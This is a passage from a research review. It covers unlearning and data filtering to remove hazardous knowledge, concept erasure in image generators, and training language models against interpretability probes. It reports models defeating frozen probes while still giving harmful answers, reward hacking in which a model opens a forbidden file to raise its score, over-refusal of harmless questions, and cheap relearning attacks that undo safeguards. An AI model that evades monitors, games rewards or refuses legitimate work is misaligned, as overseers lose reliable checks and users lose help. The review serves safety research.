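O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that a model can score 46% on the test's biology questions without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest answer. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a second test that measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so that it can't compare them.

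### Scrambling activations and imitating a novice

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), published in 2024, is the method that later studies most often use for comparison. It trains the model on two collections of text, one about the dangerous subject and one harmless. If h(x) is the activation at a chosen layer and h₀(x) is what the original model computed there, training minimises

average over dangerous text of |h(x) − k·u|² + α × average over harmless text of |h(x) − h₀(x)|²

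where u is a random direction, k sets its length and α sets how strongly to protect the harmless text. On the dangerous subject, later layers then receive something close to noise.

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), from Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, instead gives the model something sensible to imitate. They run the original model on dangerous text three times: as it is, after a sentence that attributes the text to an expert, and after one that attributes it to a novice. The edited model should then give each possible next word a probability proportional to

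P(word) × (P(word | novice) / P(word | expert))^η

where η sets the strength of the edit. Suppose the next word is either the correct technical term or a vague one. The original model gives them 60% and 40%, the "expert" version 70% and 30%, and the "novice" version 10% and 90%. With η = 1, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.1/0.7 = 0.09 and 0.4 × 0.9/0.3 = 1.2, so the technical term's probability falls to about 7%.

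Gandikota and colleagues train small add-on matrices in the early layers to match these probabilities. A second training term keeps the model's predictions on harmless text unchanged. For smaller models, a third term trains them to keep writing fluently about the removed subject.

| Model | Version | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 |
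| | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 |
| | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 |
| | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 |
| | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 |

RMU did about as well as ELM on Zephyr and much worse on Llama, although Gandikota and colleagues ran the comparison and may have tuned ELM, their own method, better. After RMU, Zephyr also wrote much less fluently about the removed subjects than it did after ELM. ELM also worked on larger models. It lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score on the biology questions from 82.7% to 32.7% and its MMLU score by 2 points.

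Another of their experiments shows that the dangerous facts are closely tied to everything else. When they left out the term that protects harmless text, Zephyr's MMLU score fell to 23.6%, no better than guessing. Even with that term, both methods slightly lowered accuracy on neighbouring harmless subjects. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes how a model can also learn to treat words from the removed text as a trigger, so its answers get worse whenever a harmless question contains them.

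### Editing the weights that store a concept

RMU and ELM change the weights by training, with no attempt to find where the knowledge is. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, try to locate it first. Their method, PISCES, works on the part of each layer that earlier research had linked to recalling facts. There, thousands of units each add a fixed list of numbers to the activation, multiplied by how strongly the unit responds to the input. PISCES edits those fixed lists:

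1. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Fel and colleagues used to find misleading cues in X-rays, describes each list as a combination of features.
2. The researchers select the features that most raise or lower the probability of words related to the concept, and check the selection by hand.
3. In every list where a selected feature is strong, they set it to a negative value and rebuild the list from its features.

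Rebuilding introduces small errors, so they leave the other lists alone.

They removed eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf, guns and uranium. The table gives each score as a percentage of the original model's. "Similar subjects" means, for example, questions about *The Lord of the Rings* after removing Harry Potter.

| Model | Method | Removed concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Removed concept after further training |
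|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

For the last column, Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained each edited model on text about the concept, after removing every passage that contained an answer to a test question. The model couldn't have learned those answers from the text, so a higher score means the edit hadn't removed them. By this measure, RMU and ELM removed almost none of the knowledge from Llama, and PISCES removed about a third.

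PISCES worked best when the autoencoder had a clear feature for the concept, as it did for golf and baseball, and worse for uranium, where it had none. This is discouraging for removing weapons knowledge, which is more like the uranium case. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) later compared the methods on eight concepts and found that PISCES removed slightly more knowledge than RMU in Gemma and slightly less in Llama. Gemma answered 6.5% of open-ended questions correctly after PISCES and 8.2% after RMU, while Llama answered 5.3% after PISCES and 4.8% after RMU.

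### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. Their filter first searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from papers on the sensitive subjects. The stricter version discarded every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for the final phase. In that final phase, a milder version passed flagged documents to a small classifier and restored those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

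On the test that scores each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. But the unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the public biology questions, so there was much less knowledge to remove than in a current model. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false information about the removed subjects. This gave no convincing improvement and often raised the filtered models' scores.

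Discarding whole documents is imprecise, because a model can learn from a few sentences in an otherwise harmless document. An early language model, for example, learned some French from short quotations in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and they either hid these tokens from the model or let the model read them without training it to predict them.

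Filtering tokens damaged biology ability less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical ability. In the largest models tested, which had 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with medical tokens hidden predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. A model trained with document filtering did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computation. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and slightly lower than unfiltered models on biology.

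A model can regain some of the removed ability from the data that remains, much as proxies can restore an erased attribute. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences with all viral proteins left out. They measured how well each model's predictions of the effects of mutations correlated with laboratory results. For viral proteins, this correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest without filtering, and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models therefore got 36% of the improvement, though the uncertainty is large (13% to 60%). A much stronger language model might similarly work out some missing facts from ordinary science, but the filtering studies above are too small to show how many.

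Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models did well on questions about the removed subject. Circuit breaking, an unlearning method that pushes activations on dangerous text away from their original directions, prevented this. The two defences worked well together, but none of their models withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied passages.

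### How long removal lasts

Further training can restore removed knowledge either by reviving what the model still stores or by teaching the model that knowledge again. To tell these apart, researchers can train the model on unrelated text, which contains little information about the removed subject.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports such a test for several unlearning methods. Training on Wikipedia articles was enough to restore the original WMDP biology scores of models treated with older methods. The paper's own method, K-FADE, resisted this training best but failed when the text was about related subjects. O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness in circuit breaking, whereas their filtered models learned nothing about the removed subject from Wikipedia. Unlearning seems mostly to hide knowledge that filtering prevents a model from learning.

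Someone with the right text can still teach a filtered model the subject. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted up to 10,000 steps of such training on 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by unlearning. Other studies have found far less resistance. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the medical experiment with models of up to about a billion parameters and counted the tokens of medical text needed to undo each defence. Their own method filters documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text.

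| Defence (1-billion-parameter model) | Medical tokens needed to undo it (millions) | Added loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 | 1.13 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| DETER | 2.09 | 0.59 |

DETER is about 20 times as durable as filtering documents and does less harm to the model's knowledge of biology than two of the alternatives. Its advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

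The gap between 0.10 million tokens here and 305 million in *Deep Ignorance* is probably due more to how recovery was measured than to the filters. Glarou and Jaggi counted a defence as undone when the model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. A model may pick up the vocabulary and style of medical writing long before it can answer questions about medicine, which is what O'Brien and colleagues tested. Their test measures something closer to what a developer wants to prevent.

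All these defences are cheap to undo. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost abilities of their largest protein model, which has 3 billion parameters, for at most about $80 of computing time. They estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Their estimate assumes full recovery at 10,000 steps, but O'Brien and colleagues say only that their models resisted attacks up to that length. The true cost could therefore be higher, though a few thousand more steps would add little.

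The text needed to restore removed knowledge may be harder to get than the computing time. O'Brien and colleagues point out that making the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000, and that truly dangerous material would take more expertise to collect. This argument is reasonable for weapons knowledge, much of which is scattered or secret, but it fails for proteins, because the removed sequences came from a standard research database.

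Larger protein models did need more computation to recover, from less than 0.04 exaFLOPs for the two smallest to between 14 and 24 for the largest. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite. It is therefore hard to predict how much computation recovery would take in models hundreds of times larger.

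Unlearning is improving too. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a step aimed at minor components of the activations, which ordinary unlearning tends to leave unchanged. Models treated this way recovered less on biology and cybersecurity questions, but still recovered some. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes only the rule that existing methods use to turn errors into weight updates, so that it treats each weight matrix as a whole instead of number by number. This reduced how much of the removed content came back after retraining for every method tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared data filters and unlearning that resists retraining among the things researchers still need to develop.

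Durability matters most for open models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. A company that keeps the weights private can control further training. If it lets customers fine-tune the model on their own data, it can reapply the unlearning edit afterwards. Reapplying K-FADE takes little compute and restores part of its effect.

### Steering an image generator away from a concept

The difference between hiding a concept and removing it is easier to see in image generators, because the concept either appears in the picture or doesn't. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the prompt. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an edit could stop a model from drawing a church. The edit could change the guidance, so that the word "church" steers the model towards something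 else, even though it can still draw churches. Or it could make pictures of churches improbable whatever the prompt says, so that the model is still guided towards a church but draws something similar instead.

They used seven erasure methods to remove ten kinds of object and three painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. With ordinary prompts, every method appeared to work. They then tested for the concept in other ways. In one test, they searched for an input that would bring it back. In another, the unedited model drew the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model finished the picture. In a third, they added extra noise at every step to make the model explore more possibilities, and kept the best of several attempts. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept.

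| Method | Ordinary prompt (%) | Searched input (%) | Finished picture (%) | Extra noise (%) | Unrelated concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
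| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

The concept survives UCE, ESD-x and RECE, as expected, since they change only the weights through which the prompt affects the image. Gradient ascent trains the whole image network to make the concept less likely. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

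No single test would have been enough to show whether a concept had been erased. STEREO, which searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains against them, did well when Lu and colleagues searched for inputs that would restore it, but much worse at completing a picture. The task-vector model also resisted searched inputs, but when given Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* with part of the canvas missing, it filled the gap with a recognisable version. Extra noise sometimes brought back a church when both kinds of input search had failed. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods steer the model away from a concept but leave its knowledge in place.

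The last column shows that the three methods that best resisted searched inputs were also the worst at drawing unrelated things, by 10 to 23 points. Lu and colleagues report that destroying a concept tends to affect related concepts more than steering does. One of their ten objects was a garbage truck. A model draws buses and cars with many of the same parts, so anyone who removes garbage trucks should test buses and cars first. It isn't always clear what counts as damage. Lu and colleagues ask whether removing Van Gogh's style should also remove Edvard Munch's, and there is no agreed answer. The same difficulty arises with weapons knowledge and the legitimate virology related to it.

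### Whether a model must understand harm to refuse it

Advocates of monitoring object that a model can't refuse harmful requests if it no longer recognises harm. Some of the best evidence for this comes from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025). They trained billion-parameter language models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Probes for toxicity were slightly more accurate in the models trained on 4chan text. Li and colleagues favour the explanation that a concept that is rare in the training data has to share its direction with unrelated concepts. In a toy model, this sharing decreased as examples of the concept became more common.

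They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic, including steering, which moves activations along a learned direction while the model generates text. The table gives the toxicity of the models' text on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Treatment | Clean data only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
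| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, but with any of the treatments it was less toxic. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its predictions of ordinary text worsened less. With strong steering, 38.5% of jailbreak attacks on it succeeded, compared with 46% for the clean model. Raising the share of toxic data above 10% made steering less effective. The untreated results in the first row also matter to developers releasing open models, because users can switch the steering off.

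O'Brien and colleagues reply that toxicity is a tendency a model can show without any particular knowledge, while weapons knowledge consists of precise facts from a small share of the training documents. A model may need examples of abuse to learn what to avoid, but it doesn't need to know how to make a nerve agent to recognise that it should refuse to explain the process. Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal fits this reply, and one of their harmful requests, for a fake news report, can be recognised as harmful without technical knowledge. But they worked with ordinary models, so they didn't test whether a model can still recognise harmful requests after knowledge has been removed.

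Rathi and Radford came closer to testing this. They trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer all others, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. Linear probes could also distinguish medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the difference shrank as the models grew, so a model can recognise a subject it knows almost nothing about. The model trained on filtered documents, however, refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

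Rathi and Radford think the filtered model only learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would explain why probes on the filtered models were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease, two subjects missing from the training data. Their test also treated every medical question as one to refuse, so it didn't measure whether the model could recognize harmful ones. A real chatbot should help a nurse with a question about an infection and refuse someone who wants to spread one, but a model may not be able to tell these questions apart if both are equally unfamiliar to it.

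The reply therefore holds for refusing a whole subject, but nobody seems to have shown that it holds for refusing only the harmful requests within one. It also doesn't justify removing the concept of harm. A filtered model that can search the web may find the missing facts there, so it needs to recognise harmful requests as much as any other model does. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could find those facts without the model's help, but this is less reassuring when the model is an agent that can read and combine hundreds of documents. A company that hosts its model can use a separate classifier, trained on the subject, to judge which requests are harmful, but anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the classifier.

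## Whether probes still work after a model is trained against them

A probe that detects harmfulness in a chatbot's activations could also help to train the chatbot. Developers could use the probe's score to decide which answers to discourage, without writing examples of good refusals. But training can lower the score without improving the answers, because the model may change the activations that the probe reads and go on behaving as before. A developer who watched only the score would wrongly think the training had worked, and could no longer rely on the probe to detect harmfulness.

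### Watching, rewarding and training through the score

Anthropic's monitor for weapons requests only watches. Its score can stop an answer, but it doesn't change the model's weights. To see what changes when the score enters training, suppose a model responds to some prompt with a harmful answer with probability p and a harmless one otherwise, and the probe gives these answers scores of s₁ and s₀. The average score is

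p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀

and a small change in the weights alters it by

(s₁ − s₀)·Δp + p·Δs₁ + (1 − p)·Δs₀

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. If low probe scores earn high rewards, training acts only through Δp. The harmful answer becomes rarer, but training puts no pressure on the model to compute different activations for the same words.

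A developer can also backpropagate through the score. Training then adjusts each weight according to its effect on the activations that the probe reads, lowering the score directly, so it acts on Δs₁ and Δs₀ as well. If p is 0.5, s₁ is 2 and s₀ is −2, the average score is 0. Training could lower it to −2 by eliminating the harmful answer, or by giving that answer the activations of a harmless one.

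Using a probe's score only as a reward removes the direct pressure on activations, but some indirect pressure remains. Training favours any wording that scores low, harmless or not, and activations can drift as the weights change, even when no probe is used in training. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review posted on LessWrong, describes one such case, in which ordinary reinforcement learning taught a model to cheat on coding tasks. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, while a new probe for that particular kind of cheating scored 1.00.

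*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) found that using a probe in training could make toxicity easier for new probes to detect afterwards. A model with a billion parameters wrote several replies to each toxic comment and was trained to prefer the least toxic one. New probes trained afterwards reached an AUROC of 0.770 when a text classifier had picked the replies, and 0.926 when a probe had. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 11% with the classifier and to 14% with the probe. This was a single noisy run, so it is weak evidence that probes are better than classifiers for picking replies, but it shows why any loss of probe accuracy should be compared with the loss from training without a probe.

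### Frozen and updated probes

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, tested the riskier option, with gradients running through the score. They used two models that readily answer harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct without its refusal direction. At each of 50 steps, the model answered 16 prompts, half of them harmful, and a probe at layer 19 scored every token of the answers. Training minimised

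average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β × KL

where z is the probe's score, positive for harmful text and negative for harmless text. A token that scores 2 costs 3, one that scores −0.5 costs 0.5, and one that scores −1 or lower costs nothing. KL measures how far the model's word probabilities on ordinary requests have moved from the original model's, and β sets how strongly to hold them in place.

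Libon and colleagues kept the probe frozen in some runs. In others, they trained it further after every step, using the updated model's activations for the same 1,500 labelled answers. They also tried requiring each answer to satisfy 16 nonlinear probes at once. The table shows how harmful the models' answers to 40 test requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the prefilled requests, an attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues it.

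| Training | Mistral | Mistral, prefilled | Llama | Llama, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Preference training on 750 pairs of answers | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

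Libon and colleagues tested only versions of these models that kept at least 95% of their original performance on three general benchmarks.

The frozen probes failed as critics predict. The probe term of the loss fell to zero, yet the models kept giving harmful answers. The activations for harmful and harmless answers still differed, but both groups had moved to the harmless side of the probe's boundary. Updating the probe puts the boundary back between the groups, so moving them together lowers the loss only briefly. Training a new probe from scratch after every step worked about as well as updating the old one, which suggests that the probe mainly needs to fit the model's current activations.

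### Recipes for a bomb

The improved models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained Llama wrote that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. When asked how to make and distribute counterfeit money, it wrote about the beauty of nature. Other answers looked compliant but contained nothing usable, and many, especially from Mistral, broke down into repetition.

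This follows from the loss, which penalises harmful activations but doesn't specify what a good answer looks like, so a recipe avoids the penalty as well as a refusal does. The models still answered ordinary questions, refusing at most 6% of a set of harmless ones that sound dangerous. But a user who gets a fajita recipe or gibberish can't tell whether the model has declined, misunderstood or malfunctioned, so a company would probably want to add some conventional refusal training.

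The results for honesty were more natural. Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against updated probes for dishonesty at 16 layers. They tested it on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe per layer, 70% with 16 nonlinear probes per layer and 75% with 16 linear probes per layer. With 100 test prompts, the improvement is probably real, but chance could explain the differences among the three setups. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and a fraudulent fossil, while the retrained model objected that the animal was real.

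### What a new probe could still read

After training models against the updated probes, Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes to them. For harmfulness, the new probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. For dishonesty, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. The concepts remained even in models trained against nonlinear probes. In one answer that turned a bomb into a dessert, a new probe's scores were highest on the word "bomb".

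But a probe that reacts to "bomb" in a dessert recipe may just be detecting alarming words. More importantly, the AUROC figures come from a fixed collection of harmful and harmless answers written by other models. They show that the retrained model still distinguishes between such texts when it processes them, but not that a probe would detect harmful behaviour the model had learned to disguise.

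For dishonesty, the new probes did much worse on MASK, the benchmark on which behaviour improved. Their AUROC there was 0.69 to 0.72, but it had been only 0.73 before training. Training hardly damaged the monitor, which was already too weak on MASK to confirm that the model had become more honest.

The improvement in harmlessness was also fragile. Libon and colleagues took the Llama model trained against 16 updated probes and fine-tuned it on 400 harmless conversations, which raised its harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.83. The same fine-tuning raised the harmfulness of the standard Llama, with its usual refusal training, only from 0.11 to 0.12. By contrast, deleting the refusal direction raised the standard model's harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.76 but barely affected the models trained against updated probes, as one would expect of models that don't rely on refusing.

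### Reading a frozen copy instead

Fel and colleagues later repeated the harmfulness experiment on the same two models but used the score differently. They had a frozen copy of the original model process each answer that the model in training wrote. The answer's position along a fixed direction, the difference of means between harmful and harmless answers, determined the reward. Each token's reward depended on the harm from that point in the answer onwards, with later harm usually counting for less. The model in training could raise its reward only by writing different text, because changing its own activations could not directly change the copy's.

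They compared this with Libon and colleagues' method, using a single updated linear probe, and with a reward from the model's own activations. The first figure in each cell is for Mistral and the second for Llama.

| Training | Harmfulness on held-out requests | Harmless questions answered (%) | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 / 0.72 | 91 / 89 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Updated probe, gradients through the score | 0.21 / 0.30 | 91 / 86 | 0.64 / 0.52 |
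| Reward from the model in training | 0.01 / 0.02 | 72 / 73 | 0.84 / 0.85 |
| Reward from the frozen copy | 0.01 / 0.03 | 67 / 81 | 0.84 / 0.85 |

At the same minimum level of general ability, the reward almost eliminated harmful answers, while the updated probe did not at any strength that Fel and colleagues tried. But they measured general ability by benchmark scores, which don't count refusals. With the frozen copy, Mistral left a third of the harmless questions unanswered. These questions are deliberately alarming in tone, but a nurse or a novelist with a legitimate reason to ask similar ones would notice the refusals.

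The comparison also omits Libon and colleagues' most effective version. In their own tests, 16 updated nonlinear probes reduced harmfulness to 0.01 for Mistral and 0.05 for Llama, close to what the frozen copy achieved. The two papers' tests may differ in detail, and most of Fel and colleagues' harmfulness results come from a single run per setting, so we can't yet conclude that the frozen copy is the better way to make a model harmless.

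### Whether the two studies conflict

Freezing ruined one method and helped the other because the two teams froze different things. Libon and colleagues froze the probe but not the model it read, so training could satisfy the probe by changing the model's activations. Fel and colleagues froze the model that did the reading, which ruled this out.

Keeping gradients from flowing through the probe mattered more than reading the reward from a frozen copy of the model. A reward read from the changing model preserved the original probe just as well. Fel and colleagues then compared using the same kind of probe as a reward and running gradients through its score. As a reward, it left the original probe's AUROC at 0.84 to 0.86. With gradients, the AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not they kept updating the training probe. In another test, they started with a loss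 that could affect the model only through the words it chose. Adding gradients through a probe was enough to lower the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 for Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 for Llama.

After 400 updates on Mistral, the old probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked a harmful answer below a harmless one. Resetting the threshold would not have repaired the probe, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

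A newly trained linear probe still worked in these runs, with an AUROC of at least 0.83. This agrees with Libon and colleagues' finding, so the papers don't contradict each other about what happens to the concept. Libon and colleagues call a model monitorable if a new linear probe works (the second of the five levels described earlier), while Fel and colleagues also test whether the original probe still works (the first level). An operator who relied on the original probe might not notice that it had failed.

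A reward doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. When Fel and colleagues trained for longer with the frozen copy, the probe kept working reasonably well, but the model became useless. Its answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which earned low harmfulness scores.

### A forbidden file

Fel and colleagues also tested whether a probe could stop reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. Qwen3.5-9B played a number game in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range that contained the target, and the exact target was in a file that the model had been told not to open. A solution on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, on the second 0.9, and on later attempts slightly less, so knowing the target could increase the reward. The model could also find the target without opening the forbidden file, because the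 target was always the lowest number in the range.

With ordinary training, the share of games in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. Fel and colleagues then penalized the model using an internal signal for forbidden actions. They compared each game's highest score along the relevant direction with those of the other games in a group of 32, and deducted up to 0.4 for each standard deviation above the group's average. This penalty easily outweighs the 0.1 the model loses when it plays honestly and needs a second attempt.

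With the penalty, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96% to 98% of the games honestly. Penalizing a random direction had no such effect. Discarding every game in which the model had opened the file worked in only one of three runs, so using the internal signal was more reliable than filtering by behavior.

The change carried over to chess puzzles that the model had not trained on, in which a forbidden file contained the best move. The original model opened the file 30% of the time. It did so 99% of the time after ordinary training on the number game, and at most 0.4% of the time after training with the penalty. The original model honestly solved 26% of the puzzles. After training with the penalty, it honestly solved 71% when a separate frozen model had supplied the scores, and 48% to 60% when the scores had come from its own activations.

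Sending gradients through the score didn't spoil the behaviour, but it reduced the original probe's accuracy on recorded games from 98% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%. In the versions that used the score only as a reward, the original probe was still 87% to 90% accurate. A new linear probe was 97% to 98% accurate in every case. As in the harmfulness experiments, the recordings came from the original model, so these results don't show whether a probe would catch new kinds of cheating.

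### The dispute over training on interpretability

These experiments bear on an older dispute about whether to train models against interpretability tools. Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes two early warnings. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In March 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz's essay "The Most Forbidden Technique" gave the practice its usual name. Mowshowitz argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model produced it or on what a tool reveals about that process. He reasoned that people need such tools to find out whether a model is misbehaving, and that training against a tool teaches the model to defeat it.

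Byrnes thinks this is right for straightforward training of language models, but sees a possible exception when the reward doesn't directly change what the detector reads. His example is human compassion. A person can feel bad just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain turns beliefs into rewards, but he thinks those rewards don't directly rewrite the beliefs. Fel and colleagues' frozen copy meets the same condition more simply. Byrnes also warns that if a model happens on a form of deception that the detector misses, rewards will make it more common, a risk that also applies to the frozen copy.

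In February 2026 Goodfire, the company behind Fel and colleagues' work, defended a broader programme in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, which proposes using interpretability to choose what a model learns from each example. For instance, a model trained on mathematics written in pirate slang will learn both the mathematics and the slang. Developers could identify the parts of the model that an example would change and keep only the changes they want. The essay concedes that deleting the direction that represents the slang fails, because the model learns the slang another way, and recommends methods that don't work against the training process. Its main example uses a probe on a frozen copy of the model to reward the model for avoiding false statements. Goodfire reports that this probe still worked on the trained model after billions of tokens of training.

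Like Libon and colleagues, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda has defended research on training models against probes without endorsing the method's use in the most advanced models. He argues that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that there is no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but not on internals. Some goals, such as acting well for the right reasons and not only because someone is watching, may also be easier to specify internally. Nanda worried most about developers repeatedly retraining the probes, which he expected to work better but to leave models harder to probe.

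Libon and colleagues' results support the first half of that prediction. Updated probes worked much better than frozen ones, but new linear probes did almost as well, whichever kind the model had been trained against. This is reassuring, though the test lasted only 50 steps and used small models. In the tiny network described earlier, frequent updates pushed a concept into a form that no linear probe could read. Other experiments have shown that some models can learn to alter their activations in ways that evade a monitor.

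Critics reply that interpretability is most valuable as a held-out test, one that the model hasn't been trained against. Finding no sign of deception inside the model is real evidence if developers trained only on its outputs, but much weaker evidence if they also trained on the internal signs. Goodfire acknowledges this tension and suggests using some tools for training and different ones for testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, while a test before release can use slow and thorough ones. But Goodfire describes this as hypothetical and admits that the tools rest on some of the same assumptions, which limits how independent the test can be.

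Hardly anyone in this dispute defends training against the only available detector and then trusting it. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* cites a rule from Daniel Kokotajlo that many on both sides could accept: developers may train on any measure of good behaviour, as long as they keep other measures, uncorrelated with it, for checking the result. The two sides disagree about the factual question of whether such measures exist. Mowshowitz's ban is sensible if training against one linear probe also makes other probes and other kinds of tools fail, but if those still work, a developer can use them to check the trained model.

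The experiments so far are partly encouraging. In both studies, a new linear probe at the same layer recovered the concept, but it needed labelled examples of the behaviour. Those are easy to get for harmful answers or a forbidden file, but nobody can label examples of a deception that hasn't been recognised yet. In that case, a tool that had never been used in training would be much more useful.

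The two sides also disagree about what AI companies will do. Nanda expected that changing how the most advanced models are trained would be so much trouble that companies would do it only for a large benefit, which leaves time for research. Some critics think the changes would take a few days. They expect companies to adopt any method that seems to stop reward hacking unless someone has already shown that it hides the problem, and they want developers to be required to show that it doesn't. More experiments on small models can't settle this disagreement, or how much there is to lose, since Nanda doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final test that critics want to protect.

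## What each choice leaves for an auditor to check

Both sides of the dispute over training against probes want a test that the developer hasn't already trained the model to pass. An outside auditor can provide one, but which tests the auditor can run depends on what the developer has done with the concept and what it will share.

| Choice | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Erasure | The eraser, the data used to fit it, and fresh labelled examples |
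| Monitoring | The probe, its threshold, its error rates and its alarm records |
| Stopping reliance | The ability to change the concept and rerun the model |

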